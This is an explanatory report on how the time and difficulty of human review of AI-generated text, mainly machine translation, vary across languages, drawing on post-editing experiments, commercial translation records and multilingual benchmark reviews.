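# How the human cost of checking AI output varies across languages

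## What checking AI output involves and how its cost is measured

Human review of AI output means reading what an AI system has written, finding the errors and correcting them before anyone relies on the text. Hospitals review translated patient instructions, and AI developers review a model's answers to grade them or test the model's safety. The reviewer has to read the language of the output, so the cost can differ between languages. That cost has several parts: the minutes each page takes, the share of errors the reviewer notices, the help that software can give, and the number of people able to do the job.

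*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator at Seattle Children's Hospital. The researchers used it to translate 34 leaflets on caring for a child after a hospital visit into Spanish, Somali, Simplified Chinese and Vietnamese. They divided the leaflets into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, and professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a machine or a person had translated it. The machine translations contained an error serious enough to affect care in 10 of the 148 sections in Spanish (7%) and 136 in Somali (92%). Human translations had such errors in 7% of sections in Spanish and 13% in Somali, so the leaflets were not much harder for a person to translate into Somali.

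The Spanish reviewer reads about fourteen correct sections for every one with an error, and the main risk is that their attention slips. The Somali reviewer has to fix nearly everything and might do better to discard the draft. The hospital also has to find a Somali reviewer, and the US has far fewer interpreters and far less translated material for Somali than for Spanish.

The Seattle figures are limited because different translators scored different languages, nobody recorded how long the work took, and the engine was a dedicated translation system, not a large language model (LLM). Results with newer systems conflict. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading LLMs on 22 medical documents and found no significant gap in preserved meaning between languages with much online text and those with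 little. But it relied on automatic similarity scores, with no human readers. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic health sentences in 36 languages. Scores were good for the major languages but very poor for translation into a few others, such as Dinka. Somali scores had dropped on one service.

### The steps of a check

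Checking AI output involves reading it, noticing errors, deciding whether they matter, repairing them, and settling disagreements between reviewers. The protocol in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) follows much the same order. Annotators mark the faulty words, give each error a type and a severity, and write a corrected version with minimal changes. They then answer a control question about whether they have captured every important error.

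The difficulty of checking AI output depends on what the reviewer must compare. If the source and the output are in the same language, the reviewer needs to read only that language. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians needed 5.1 minutes per text on average to review AI drafts of Chinese patient texts, compared with 18.5 minutes to rewrite one themselves. Checking a translation normally requires someone who reads both languages. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which examines translations of the ancient physician Galen's Greek, warns that fluent output can hide serious errors from anyone who cannot read the source.

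Checking AI output takes time even when it contains no errors, because the reviewer must still decide whether each sentence needs correcting. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors correcting English sentences and found that this decision was among the biggest influences on how long they took.

Someone who doesn't read the language can do part of the work of deciding whether an error matters. In one example from Seattle, a translated leaflet on what to expect after surgery had "changes in poetry" where the original had "changes in sensation". Once a translator has explained the mistake in English, a doctor who doesn't read Somali can judge how dangerous it is. Martos and colleagues used a similar process, in which two pediatricians rescored errors when translators were unsure of their clinical impact.

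Repair requires someone who writes the language well. In a heavily inflected language, replacing one noun may force changes to the adjectives and verbs around it. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) caution in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* that correcting a poor draft may take more effort than translating from scratch.

Settling disagreements requires a second qualified person. For the medical test set in *HealMed* (2026), one expert scored and corrected each translation, and another scored it independently and checked the correction. How often two experts disagree varies a good deal. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), pairs of experts rating medical translations agreed 99.0% of the time in French, 99.9% in Swahili and 70.0% in Yoruba. On accuracy alone, the Yoruba pair agreed on 53.0% of items. These are raw percentages over three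 broad grades, so agreement will be high whenever both experts give nearly everything the top grade. Resolving the Yoruba disagreements would still take somebody's time, but the Swahili result suggests that not every language with little data has this problem.

### Time, keystrokes and mental effort

Most methods for measuring this work come from research on post-editing, which means correcting a machine-produced text until it is fit for use. In a 2001 book, the translation scholar Hans Krings divided the effort into three kinds. Temporal effort is the time post-editing takes. Technical effort is the physical work of changing the text, which researchers count in keystrokes or edits. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to correct a fault. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from eye movements or pauses in typing.

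Time, amount of editing and mental effort can differ because a hard problem may need only a small edit. A reviewer may spend a minute comparing a dosage with the source and then change one digit, or retype a clumsy paragraph almost without thinking.

Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021), in *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, measured time, keystrokes and pauses in professional translators working on news text. Compared with translating from scratch, post-editing raised output from 359 to 979 words an hour, cut keystrokes by 59% and reduced the number of pauses per sentence from 31 to 12. The remaining pauses were no shorter. Translators also waited about 37 seconds on average before they began editing a machine draft, slightly longer than before translating from scratch, and a count of edits doesn't include that time.

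Time and mental effort can also diverge depending on the type of text. In *How does the post-editing of neural machine translation compare with from-scratch translation?*, Jia, Carl and Wang (2019) gave 30 Chinese translation students two specialised texts (a patient leaflet and a dishwasher manual) and two general ones (promotional brochures). Post-editing reduced mental effort for both types, but it saved significant time only on the specialised texts. A study that measured only time would have missed the benefit for the brochures. This is a reason to prefer experiments that record several measures, as the six-language post-editing experiment DivEMT does.

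### Counting edits

The most common measure of technical effort is HTER (Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) proposed in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. It is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's text into the reviewer's corrected version, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit, and so does moving a run of words of any length.

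One of the Seattle errors, shortened and put into English, makes a convenient example:

- Machine output: Check that the test tube is in place before each feeding.
- Corrected text: Check that the nasogastric tube is in place before each feeding.

The reviewer has replaced one word, and the corrected sentence has eleven (leaving out the full stop, which the strict method counts as a token), so HTER is 1/11, or about 9%. Martos and colleagues put this error in their worst category, harm to the patient. If a careless reviewer missed the tube error and only moved "before each feeding" to the front, that would be one shift in eleven words, and HTER would again be about 9%. HTER measures how much a reviewer changed but not whether the change mattered.

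"Human-targeted" means that the output is compared with a correction of that same output. When it is compared with an independent translation instead, harmless differences in wording count as errors. Snover and colleagues give the example of a fluent news sentence that was missing only the word "American" but still scored 31%. Snover (2009) stresses that annotators must make as few edits as they can, so that only true errors count. The original formula differs slightly from the one above. It divides by the average length of the independent translations, so that annotators can't lower their scores by writing long corrections.

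HTER is also hard to compare across languages because it counts words, and a word is not the same unit everywhere. Agglutinative languages build words from strings of suffixes, so one word may carry what English spreads over four, and a single wrong suffix counts for more in the score. Chinese, Khmer and Burmese do not mark word boundaries with spaces, and Bansal and colleagues switched to a character-based measure for them. Even within one language, HTER is a rough guide to cost. In the Hindi experiment it correlated at 0.70 with keystrokes but only 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses, so it accounted for less than a third of the variation in time.

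### Errors found and errors left

Effort is only half of the account. The other half is what the review achieves, and that takes four more terms. The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error before any review. Coverage is the share of all outputs that a human reviews. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that the reviewer notices. The residual error rate is the share of outputs still faulty afterwards. If reviewers pick outputs at random, repair everything they notice and introduce no new errors, then:

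residual error rate = error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Suppose a health agency produces 1,000 short texts in each of two languages and has reviewers read half of them.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% (50 texts) | 20% (200 texts) |
| Coverage | 50% (500 texts) | 50% (500 texts) |
| Faulty texts among those reviewed | 25 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
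| Texts corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Edit rate (share of reviewed texts changed) | 4% | 4% |
| Residual error rate | 3% (30 texts) | 18% (180 texts) |

The agency's records show 500 texts read and 20 corrected for each language, yet readers of language B receive six times as many faulty texts. An edit rate is roughly the error rate multiplied by the detection rate, so a low edit rate alone doesn't show whether the texts contain few errors or the checkers miss many of them.

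One of the ten translators in the Hindi experiment accepted 68% of the machine's sentences unchanged, almost three times the next highest share. Ahsan and colleagues removed that person's data. They were probably right to, but they could only do so because nine other translators were working on the same material. A hospital with one reviewer for a language can't make that comparison. Conscientious reviewers also accept too much of the machine's output, though to a lesser degree. Snover and colleagues had new annotators go over sentences that others had already corrected. The new annotators changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small slips, because the original annotators had "typically erred in favor of the system output".

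Lopez and colleagues suggest occasionally asking translators to justify leaving a sentence unedited. This may keep translators alert, but measuring the errors they miss requires someone to read the text again independently or plant known errors in it beforehand.

### What "low-resource" means

Researchers often sort languages into "high-resource" and "low-resource" and expect AI output in low-resource languages to need more checking. A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak it. Labelled data are examples that people have annotated for a task, such as sentences marked as positive or negative.

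The usual reference for grouping languages by available data is the six-class scheme that Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) present in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They used Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) describes the classes in plainer terms and gives the same counts of languages.

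| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Greenlandic |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
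| 4 | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Vietnamese |
| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

Researchers choose where to draw the line between "low" and "high". *HealMed* counts classes 2 and 3 as lower-resource, while Anyaegbuna and colleagues count a language as low if it makes up less than 0.1% of a large web archive. The label also predicts only roughly how well a model will do. Thai, Swahili and Zulu are all lower-resource, but in *HealMed*, AI models lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy in Thai relative to English, compared with 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. The loss in Thai was about the same as in Japanese and Chinese.

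People also use "low-resource" loosely for other conditions that affect checking differently. One is having few speakers, but a language's number of speakers doesn't reliably indicate how much data or digital support it has. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 datasets listed in the catalogues, while Somali, with about 18 million, had 5,500 articles and two datasets. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of how 150 papers use the term, reports that Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Greenlandic, with about 50,000.

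Martos and colleagues note that machine translation tends to do worse between languages with very different syntax, such as English and Chinese. In Seattle, 52% of the machine-translated Chinese sections had clinically serious errors, against 41% of the Vietnamese ones, even though Chinese is among the languages with the most data. Plentiful data evidently did not make up for the grammatical difference, at least for this engine.

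The *Zeno's Paradox* survey treats the supply of trained reviewers as a separate constraint on a language. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, but *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) limited its human evaluation to 50 sentences and three evaluators per language because annotators were scarce. Ancient Greek has no native speakers and very little text by modern standards, but universities have trained people to read it closely for centuries, so a project working on Galen can look there for reviewers.

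## Correction time across languages in controlled experiments

To compare how long correction takes in different languages, researchers need translators in each language to work on the same source text with the same tools and instructions. Otherwise a language may look slow only because its translators had harder documents. Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) ran such an experiment in *DivEMT*, recording 18 professional translators, three per language, as they translated the same English documents into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

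### The same documents in six languages

The main part of the experiment used 107 documents of three to five sentences each, taken from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks. Translators worked from scratch, by correcting a Google Translate draft, or by correcting a draft from mBART-50, an open-source multilingual translation system. In every language, the three translators each used a different method on the same document, and they switched methods between documents. A hard document or a slow translator therefore affected all three methods about equally. The translators didn't know that the drafts came from two systems.

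The participants worked in a plain editor that logged their time, keystrokes and pauses. They could look things up online but could not use other translation software, and the finished text had to be good enough to publish. They will have spent some of their time on style, so a hospital checking only for wrong doses would probably need less time.

The researchers chose six languages with similar amounts of training data. mBART-50's translation training used between 104,000 and 233,000 sentence pairs for each of the six, while its other languages had between 4,000 and 45 million. All six are therefore mid-resourced, and the experiment cannot show how long correction takes in a low-resource language. But the similar amounts of data make unequal training an unlikely reason for differences between the six, at least for mBART-50, since Google's training data is not public.

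Before analysing the results, Sarti and colleagues removed 17 sentences from all six languages because at least one translator had spent more than 45 minutes on each. Nearly all of these long times came from the Vietnamese translators.

### Speed, gain and edits

The table gives median speeds in English source words per minute. The gains are medians of the individual speed-ups, so they don't exactly match the ratios of the speeds. The last column shows the speed with Google's drafts as minutes per 1,000 words.

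| Language | From scratch | Google draft | mBART-50 draft | Gain, Google | Gain, mBART-50 | Minutes per 1,000 words, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 119% | 61% | 35 |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 34% | 12% | 39 |
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 | 16.3 | 84% | 10% | 46 |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 96% | 95% | 54 |
| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 32% | 23% | 77 |
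| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 71% | 14% | 81 |

Correcting a machine draft was faster than translating from scratch in every language, and Google's drafts were quicker to correct than mBART-50's. Correcting 1,000 words of Google's output took more than twice as long in Ukrainian as in Dutch.

The speed gain over translating from scratch is a poor guide to how long correction takes. Turkish translators gained only 34% from Google's drafts because they were already fast, but they needed just 39 minutes per 1,000 words. Italian translators roughly doubled their speed and took 54 minutes. The speed gain is useful for deciding whether to use machine translation at all, but budgeting for reviewers requires knowing the correction time.

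The amount of editing followed a similar pattern. Dutch and Italian translators left about 25% of Google's sentences untouched, while Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators left about 3%. Measured by HTER (word edits divided by the length of the corrected text), Ukrainian needed the most editing with both systems. Vietnamese came next with Google's drafts, and the other four languages needed relatively little. Sarti and colleagues call the untouched sentences "errorless", but they did not assess the quality of the finished translations, so some of those sentences may contain errors that the translator missed.

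Translators' impressions of their own speed were unreliable. Four of the 18 said that correcting drafts was slower than translating from scratch, although it had saved all of them time. The researchers suspect that a few very bad drafts influenced these opinions more than the typical draft did.

### Separating the language from the translator

The translators' speeds differed about as much without machine help as with it, so the table can't be read as a ranking of how good machine translation was in each language. The Turkish translators were 2.2 times as fast as the Ukrainians when working from scratch, and the fastest group was 2.3 times as fast as the slowest when working with Google's drafts. The order changed only in that Dutch overtook Turkish and Italian overtook Vietnamese. Sarti and colleagues could not explain the differences in speed when translating from scratch. Turkish ought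 to have been slow, because it has the most complex word forms of the six languages and the sentence structure least like English.

A simple explanation is that three people are too few to represent a language. To allow for individual differences, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that gives each translator and each sentence a baseline of its own. In outline:

log(editing time) = sentence length + language + method + (language × method) + translator's baseline + sentence's baseline

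The model uses the logarithm of time, so its effects multiply. The coefficient for Google's drafts in Ukrainian is −0.49, and e^−0.49 is 0.61, so the drafts cut editing time by 39%. For Dutch, a further −0.41 is added to the coefficient, which brings the reduction to 59%. The table gives this reduction for each language and how much longer the slowest of the three translators took than the fastest, calculated from their baselines.

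| Language | Time saved by Google's drafts | Slowest translator's time as a multiple of the fastest's |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 59% | 2.5 |
| Italian | 59% | 2.2 |
| Turkish | 47% | 1.9 |
| Arabic | 45% | 1.9 |
| Ukrainian | 39% | 2.0 |
| Vietnamese | 30% | 1.4 |

The gap between two Dutch translators was larger than the gap between Dutch and Ukrainian.

Everyone worked both with and without drafts, so the model can separate the effect of a draft from a translator's general speed. That makes the overall result, that drafts save time, quite secure. But each language had only three translators, so their individual speeds can't be separated from the general speed of the language. For work from scratch, the Dutch translators needed an estimated 44% less time than the Ukrainians, but with so few people this could be chance (p = 0.07). Only Turkish differed from Ukrainian at the usual 5% significance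 level.

The differences in time saved look far more certain, with p-values below one in ten billion for Dutch and Italian, but these p-values are probably too small. The model allows each translator a different baseline speed but assumes that everyone working in the same language gets the same proportional benefit from a draft. If one Dutch translator were unusually good at working from drafts, the model would attribute that person's extra time savings to the language.

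Practice is another possible cause. In the Dutch and Italian groups, which had the largest gains, two of the three translators in each said that post-editing had made up at least 40% of their work in the past year. For all three Turkish translators it was under 20%. But the Ukrainian translators also had years of post-editing experience, so practice can't explain everything.

### How much translators of one language differ

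The English–Hindi experiment gives a better idea of how much individuals vary, because Ahsan and colleagues had usable data from nine translators working in a single language. Machine drafts raised their output by 172% on average, equivalent to a 63% cut in time, which is slightly more than the saving estimated for Dutch. But individual gains ranged from −7% to 411%.

Most of this variation correlated with how often translators accepted a sentence unchanged. Five translators left between 16% and 25% of the drafts unchanged and gained between 169% and 411%. The other four left at most 3% unchanged and gained no more than 105%. DivEMT found almost the same split between languages, with about 25% unchanged in Dutch and Italian and 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. The Hindi translators, however, were all correcting the same drafts into the same language. DivEMT had three translators per language,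 so some of the difference between Dutch and Ukrainian could easily come from how willing those particular people were to leave a sentence alone.

The fast translators may have been efficient or careless. Five evaluators compared 47 pairs of finished Hindi translations, one made from a draft and one from scratch, and had no significant preference. This suggests that post-editing doesn't generally lower quality. But the sample included only three corrected sentences from each translator, so it can't show whether those who accepted the most drafts also missed the most errors.

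The large average gain in Hindi partly reflects how slowly the translators worked from scratch, at about 6 words a minute, which was slower than any group in DivEMT. With a draft they managed 16, which would put them between the Italian and Vietnamese groups. This comparison is loose because the texts were different and most of the Hindi translators had only two to five years of experience. Ahsan and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments found smaller gains because translators working "from scratch" could reuse sentences from a database of past translations.

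Vocabulary may also slow correction. In a 2015 experiment that Ahsan and colleagues summarise, students corrected machine translations of a bioelectromagnetism textbook in seven languages. Correcting the Indian languages took three to five times as long as correcting the others. The experimenters attributed this to technical terms, which differ more from English in Indian languages than in the others they tested. Ahsan and colleagues chose news articles for their own experiment partly to avoid this problem, so correcting medical or legal texts may take longer than they measured.

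### How grammar affects the work and the measurement

Languages differ in how many forms a word can take, and a system translating into a language with many forms has more ways to pick the wrong one. One measure of this is the mean size of paradigm, the average number of different forms in which each dictionary word appears in a text. Among the languages in DivEMT, it is 1.00 for Vietnamese (whose words don't change form), 1.16 for Dutch, 1.30 for Italian, 1.42 for Ukrainian, 1.67 for Arabic and 2.28 for Turkish.

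Arabic poses an extra difficulty for translation systems, which split words into frequent fragments and learn how the fragments combine. This suits languages that add endings to a stem, but Arabic often changes the vowels inside a word instead, so the fragments don't match units of meaning well.

The gains with mBART-50 partly fit this account. They were large in Italian and Dutch, which are related to English and have fairly simple word forms, but only 10% to 14% in Arabic, Turkish and Ukrainian. Ukrainian is also related to English, though distantly, so its richer word forms are a plausible reason for its smaller gain. A 2024 reanalysis of the same recordings also linked complex word forms to effort, reporting more editing time, more keystrokes and more frequent pauses in Ukrainian and Turkish.

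Vietnamese has the simplest word forms of the six languages, yet its translators were slow, left few sentences unchanged and gained the least from Google's drafts. The reanalysis suggests that sentence structure may be responsible. Word forms don't explain the Turkish results well either, since the Turkish translators were the fastest when translating from scratch and the second fastest when editing Google's drafts. Word forms probably do affect correction time, but six languages are too few to tell how much, as Sarti and colleagues acknowledge.

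Grammar also distorts HTER, since a wrong suffix weighs more where words are long. In this made-up example, the system has made the same mistake in English and in Turkish, writing "in our houses" for "from our houses":

- English: "The children came in our houses" becomes "The children came from our houses".
- Turkish: "Çocuklar evlerimizde geldi" becomes "Çocuklar evlerimizden geldi".

Each correction replaces one word. The English sentence has six words and the Turkish one has three, so HTER is 17% in English and 33% in Turkish. Counting letters reverses the order, because the English reviewer changes or adds four letters out of 28 (14%), while the Turkish reviewer adds one out of 25 (4%). But both reviewers had to notice the same mistake, which probably took them about the same time.

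Vietnamese complicates the count in another way because it puts spaces between syllables. One corrected sentence in DivEMT uses "đường thủy nội địa" for "inland waterways", which a program that splits text at spaces would count as four words.

To see how much this matters, Sarti and colleagues repeated their comparison with a character-level version of HTER. Arabic and Turkish looked slightly better relative to the other languages, but the overall pattern was the same, so the way HTER counts words can't explain why Ukrainian needed so much more editing than Dutch. The word-level version tracked speed slightly better than the character-level one, perhaps because deciding that a word is wrong takes the same time however many letters need changing.

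### Why automatic quality scores predict time badly

Estimating correction time from an automatic score would be cheaper than timing translators. Two common scores are BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation, and COMET, which uses a neural network trained on human quality ratings. Sarti and colleagues calculated both for all their drafts. On BLEU, Google's output scored highest in Vietnamese (45.1) and lowest in Dutch (29.1), although Vietnamese translators gained the least from it and Dutch translators the most. Dutch also scored lowest on COMET.

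This is partly because the scores aren't designed for comparing languages. BLEU, for instance, depends on how a language divides its text into words. The scores work better for comparing two systems in the same language. Google's drafts scored higher than mBART-50's on both measures in all six languages, and translators corrected them faster in all six. But the size of the improvement in score is a poor guide to the time saved. BLEU roughly doubled in both Arabic and Turkish, while the gain over working from scratch rose from 10% to 84% in Arabic and only from 12% to 34% in Turkish. In Italian, BLEU rose by a third and the gain barely changed.

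Upgrading to a translation system with a slightly better score may not reduce the hours reviewers need, because smaller improvements in score may save no time. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes a 2021 experiment in which 30 professionals corrected output from 13 translation engines. The experimenters found that the relationship between quality and productivity was much more complicated than earlier work had suggested. The texts were in English and Czech, and according to Sarti and colleagues, correcting a draft took about as long as translating from scratch.

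### Speeds in commercial translation

Experiments are small, and people may work differently when researchers are recording them. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, used records from the translation company TranslateMedia that run from January 2019 to June 2021 and cover 90 million words, 879 freelance linguists and 11 language pairs. In each job, one person translated the text or corrected a machine draft, and a second person revised the result.

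The table gives words per hour for the middle half of jobs. A quarter of jobs were slower than the first number and a quarter were faster than the second.

| Language pair | Translating from scratch | Correcting a machine draft | Revising the corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Danish | 530–1,420 | 810–1,800 | 4,400–10,450 |
| English–Dutch | 440–1,010 | 680–1,740 | 2,330–6,380 |
| English–Finnish | 470–910 | 490–980 | 1,870–4,390 |
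| English–French | 320–680 | 800–1,610 | 2,130–5,350 |
| English–German | 310–750 | 480–1,310 | 2,080–6,110 |
| English–Italian | 290–720 | 500–1,420 | 1,730–4,380 |
| English–Polish | 270–870 | 290–860 | 1,040–2,820 |
| English–Portuguese | 330–710 | 390–750 | 1,940–5,260 |
| English–Spanish | 350–890 | 650–1,470 | 2,160–5,220 |
| English–Swedish | 780–2,080 | 550–2,070 | 2,820–6,860 |
| French–English | 270–710 | 740–1,150 | 1,540–6,060 |
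| All pairs | 330–820 | 530–1,440 | 1,990–5,540 |

These speeds agree reasonably well with the experimental ones. The Dutch translators in DivEMT corrected Google's drafts at about 1,720 words an hour, near the top of the commercial range for Dutch, and the Italians at about 1,120, well inside the range for Italian. Both sets of speeds leave out some working time. The company's software, for example, excluded any pause of more than two minutes, even if the translator was researching a term.

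On average, correcting a draft was 66% faster than translating from scratch, taking about 40% less time. The average speed gain was 130% from English into French, while work into Swedish was 7% slower with a draft. For Polish, the simple average was an 18% gain, but a few extremely fast jobs produced it. One translator supposedly corrected 9,721 words in an hour, about as fast as anyone could read the source and the draft, while also editing a fifth of the text. Without the 11% of jobs that were statistical outliers, correcting Polish drafts was 4% slower than translating from scratch.

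In both Polish and Finnish, which have complex word forms, drafts gave little or no help in most jobs, which fits the idea that grammar matters. But drafts helped a great deal in Spanish and barely at all in Portuguese, although the two languages have very similar grammars. Terribile also cites a test on banking texts in which drafts raised speed from 585 to 934 words an hour from German into French, but only from 453 to 495 from German into Italian. Differences this large between closely related languages must come mostly from something other than grammar, such as the translators, the texts or the quality of the system.

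The company's records aren't enough to determine which. Managers chose the jobs that seemed suitable for machine translation, and these tended to be well-structured, repetitive texts. Most were marketing material. Some language pairs also had few linguists. Only 14 worked on machine drafts in Swedish, including those who revised them. The records are therefore weak evidence of why languages differ, though they are good evidence of what speeds to expect in commercial work.

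The revision column is closer to the checking in many oversight schemes, since a second person reads a text that should already be right. Revisers typically covered between 1,990 and 5,540 words an hour, about four times the speed of correcting a raw draft. Polish was again the slowest. The Danish figures are less reliable because many recorded speeds were impossibly high.

Revisers also worked 38% faster on average when the first translator had started from a machine draft, even though the company asked for the same quality. Terribile suggests that these texts may have been easier or better translated, or that revisers took less care because they had a lower opinion of post-editing. The records contain no independent check of quality, so it is unclear whether revisers had fewer errors to correct or missed more of them.

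Some agencies pay translators by the number of characters they change, so a reviewer who carefully read a correct page would earn nothing. Terribile tested whether the amount of editing reflects the time translators spend, using Kendall's tau, a correlation measure that runs from −1 to 1. A value near −1 would mean that heavier editing almost always went with slower work. The correlation was −0.37 for edits to the machine's output, and between −0.27 and −0.44 in individual language pairs. Including edits to sentences reused from earlier translations weakened it to −0.19. In a later article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists, Terribile asks agencies to stop paying by edits, arguing that it is unfair and may encourage translators to make needless changes.

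### Newer systems and drafts from language models

All these timings come from systems that are now at least five years old. Sarti and colleagues collected their Google drafts in October 2021, before large language models came into wide use for translation. Comparing their two systems gives some idea of how better drafts affect correction time. Switching from mBART-50 to Google's better drafts saved a lot of time in Arabic, Dutch and Ukrainian, and less in Turkish, Vietnamese and Italian. But the gap between languages barely changed. The fastest group was 2.2 times as fast as the slowest with mBART-50's drafts and 2.3 times as fast with Google's.

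Timing studies with language-model drafts are still small. In *Extending CREAMT* (2025), four professional translators worked on a science-fiction novel, correcting draft translations from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral-7B adapted to literature. Correcting them took significantly less time than translating by hand, but the result applies only to translation between well-supported languages.

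van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, timed eight professionals as they corrected language-model drafts of English news and biomedical texts in Dutch. They ran the clock from the moment a translator opened a text until they saved it, so the times include reading and looking things up. The eight still differed a great deal in speed, and on average they worked no faster when the software highlighted suspected errors. Nobody translated from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the drafts saved.

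*QE4PE* (2025) tested professionals correcting Italian and Dutch translations. The length of the machine's output was one of the main influences on editing time. The fastest Dutch translators passed 300 characters a minute, or very roughly 50 words, well above the Dutch median in DivEMT. But Dutch and Italian already had the largest gains in 2021, so their results can't establish whether newer drafts have made correction quicker in Ukrainian or Vietnamese.

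## How much correction output in low-resource languages needs

The timed experiments described so far mostly cover languages with a fair amount of training data. For languages with less, most of the evidence is a count of how often reviewers changed the output, and only a few researchers timed the work.

### Reviewing translated test questions in India

The chipmaker NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, describe a large review in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), which appeared in October. They translated English test sets for AI models into Indian languages, including science questions, mathematics problems and programming exercises. A bad translation can change which answer is correct, so they checked each item in several stages:

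1. A leading language model translated the whole item at once, following instructions written for that test set.
2. A program checked the structure, such as the number and order of the answer options.
3. An AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output) marked errors and gave a score out of 100. Items scoring at least 98 passed.
4. A model corrected only the faulty words in the failed items, and the judge scored them again.
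5. Native speakers reviewed every item that still failed and a random 20% of those that had passed.

The judge passed 89.8% of items the first time and 48.5% of the rest after correction. It found major or critical errors in 1,721 items before correction and 170 after.

The native speakers compared each translation with the English and decided whether it kept the meaning and still tested the same thing. They found that 26.9% of the items the judge had passed were invalid, which is the judge's false-accept rate. The judge also rejected good translations, since 45.2% of the items that still failed after correction needed no change.

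At these rates, about 947 of every 1,000 items would pass and 53 would fail. Reviewers would read the 53 failures and 189 of the passes. The other 758 would be released unread, and if they resembled the sample, about 204 of them would be invalid. This estimate may be too high, because the paper describes the sample inconsistently. According to the main text, reviewers sampled from all items that passed, but a caption says they sampled only from those that passed after correction. If the caption is right, the 26.9% applies only to translations that had already failed once, and those that passed the first time are probably better.

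The results varied widely between languages. Reviewers changed 82.0% of the items they read in Punjabi, 60.3% in Nepali and 35.2% in Odia. They judged 95.9% valid in Nepali, but only 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil. The paper doesn't report how many reviewers or items there were for each language. The reviewed items included all the worst translations, so the edit rates overstate how much correction the output as a whole would need.

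These figures don't show whether low-resource languages need more correction, because the paper counts all five languages among its twelve "high-resource" Indian languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also produced training text in ten languages with less data, such as Santali and Bodo, but had not yet established how well the judge's scores for those languages match native speakers' opinions.

Odia's low edit rate is surprising given how poor the Odia translations were elsewhere in the project. When another model translated training documents, an AI judge accepted 66% of the Odia text at the first attempt, compared with 81% of the Punjabi. An automatic check of an early sample flagged stray text in other scripts in 41% of Odia documents and 19% of Punjabi ones. The model that translated the test questions may have been better at Odia, or the Odia reviewers may have been more lenient.

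### Why edit rate and validity can differ

An edit rate counts every item that a reviewer changed, including valid ones that still do their job. If the two Nepali figures cover the same items, at most 4.1% were invalid, so at least 56% were valid translations that reviewers changed anyway. For example, they might have replaced an English term spelled in Nepali letters with a Nepali word.

A tiny edit can also fix an invalid test question. One science question offers the answers R, rr, Rr and RR, which stand for different combinations of genes. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so if a translator writes the answers in the local script, the last three become identical. Restoring the Latin letters takes a few keystrokes and makes the question answerable again.

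Reviewers who correct only errors will report very different edit rates from reviewers who also improve the style, even when the translations are equally good. Comparing languages by edit rate therefore requires knowing which kind of reviewer each language had.

### Seven changes in 200

In *CULTIVAR*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reported even lower edit counts for two languages that few people would expect AI to handle especially well. They took 200 sentences from FLORES, a standard set of English sentences with translations into many languages, choosing ones that contained at least two names of people, places, organisations or the like. GPT-5.5 then adapted each sentence and its translation to a particular country by replacing foreign names and events with local ones.

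Each of the 27 combinations of language and country had a single annotator, who knew the language and had lived in the country. Most annotators were language-technology researchers, and all are co-authors of the paper. On average, they accepted 70% of the adapted pairs unchanged, edited about 28% and restored the original in the rest. The table shows a selection. The first count includes restored pairs and pairs in which the annotator edited only the English.

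| Language and country | Pairs changed, out of 200 | Pairs with an edit to the non-English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino, Philippines | 7 | 6 |
| Malagasy, Madagascar | 13 | 13 |
| Polish, Poland | 24 | 2 |
| Konkani, India | 26 | 18 |
| Yoruba, Nigeria | 73 | 72 |
| German, Germany | 83 | 81 |
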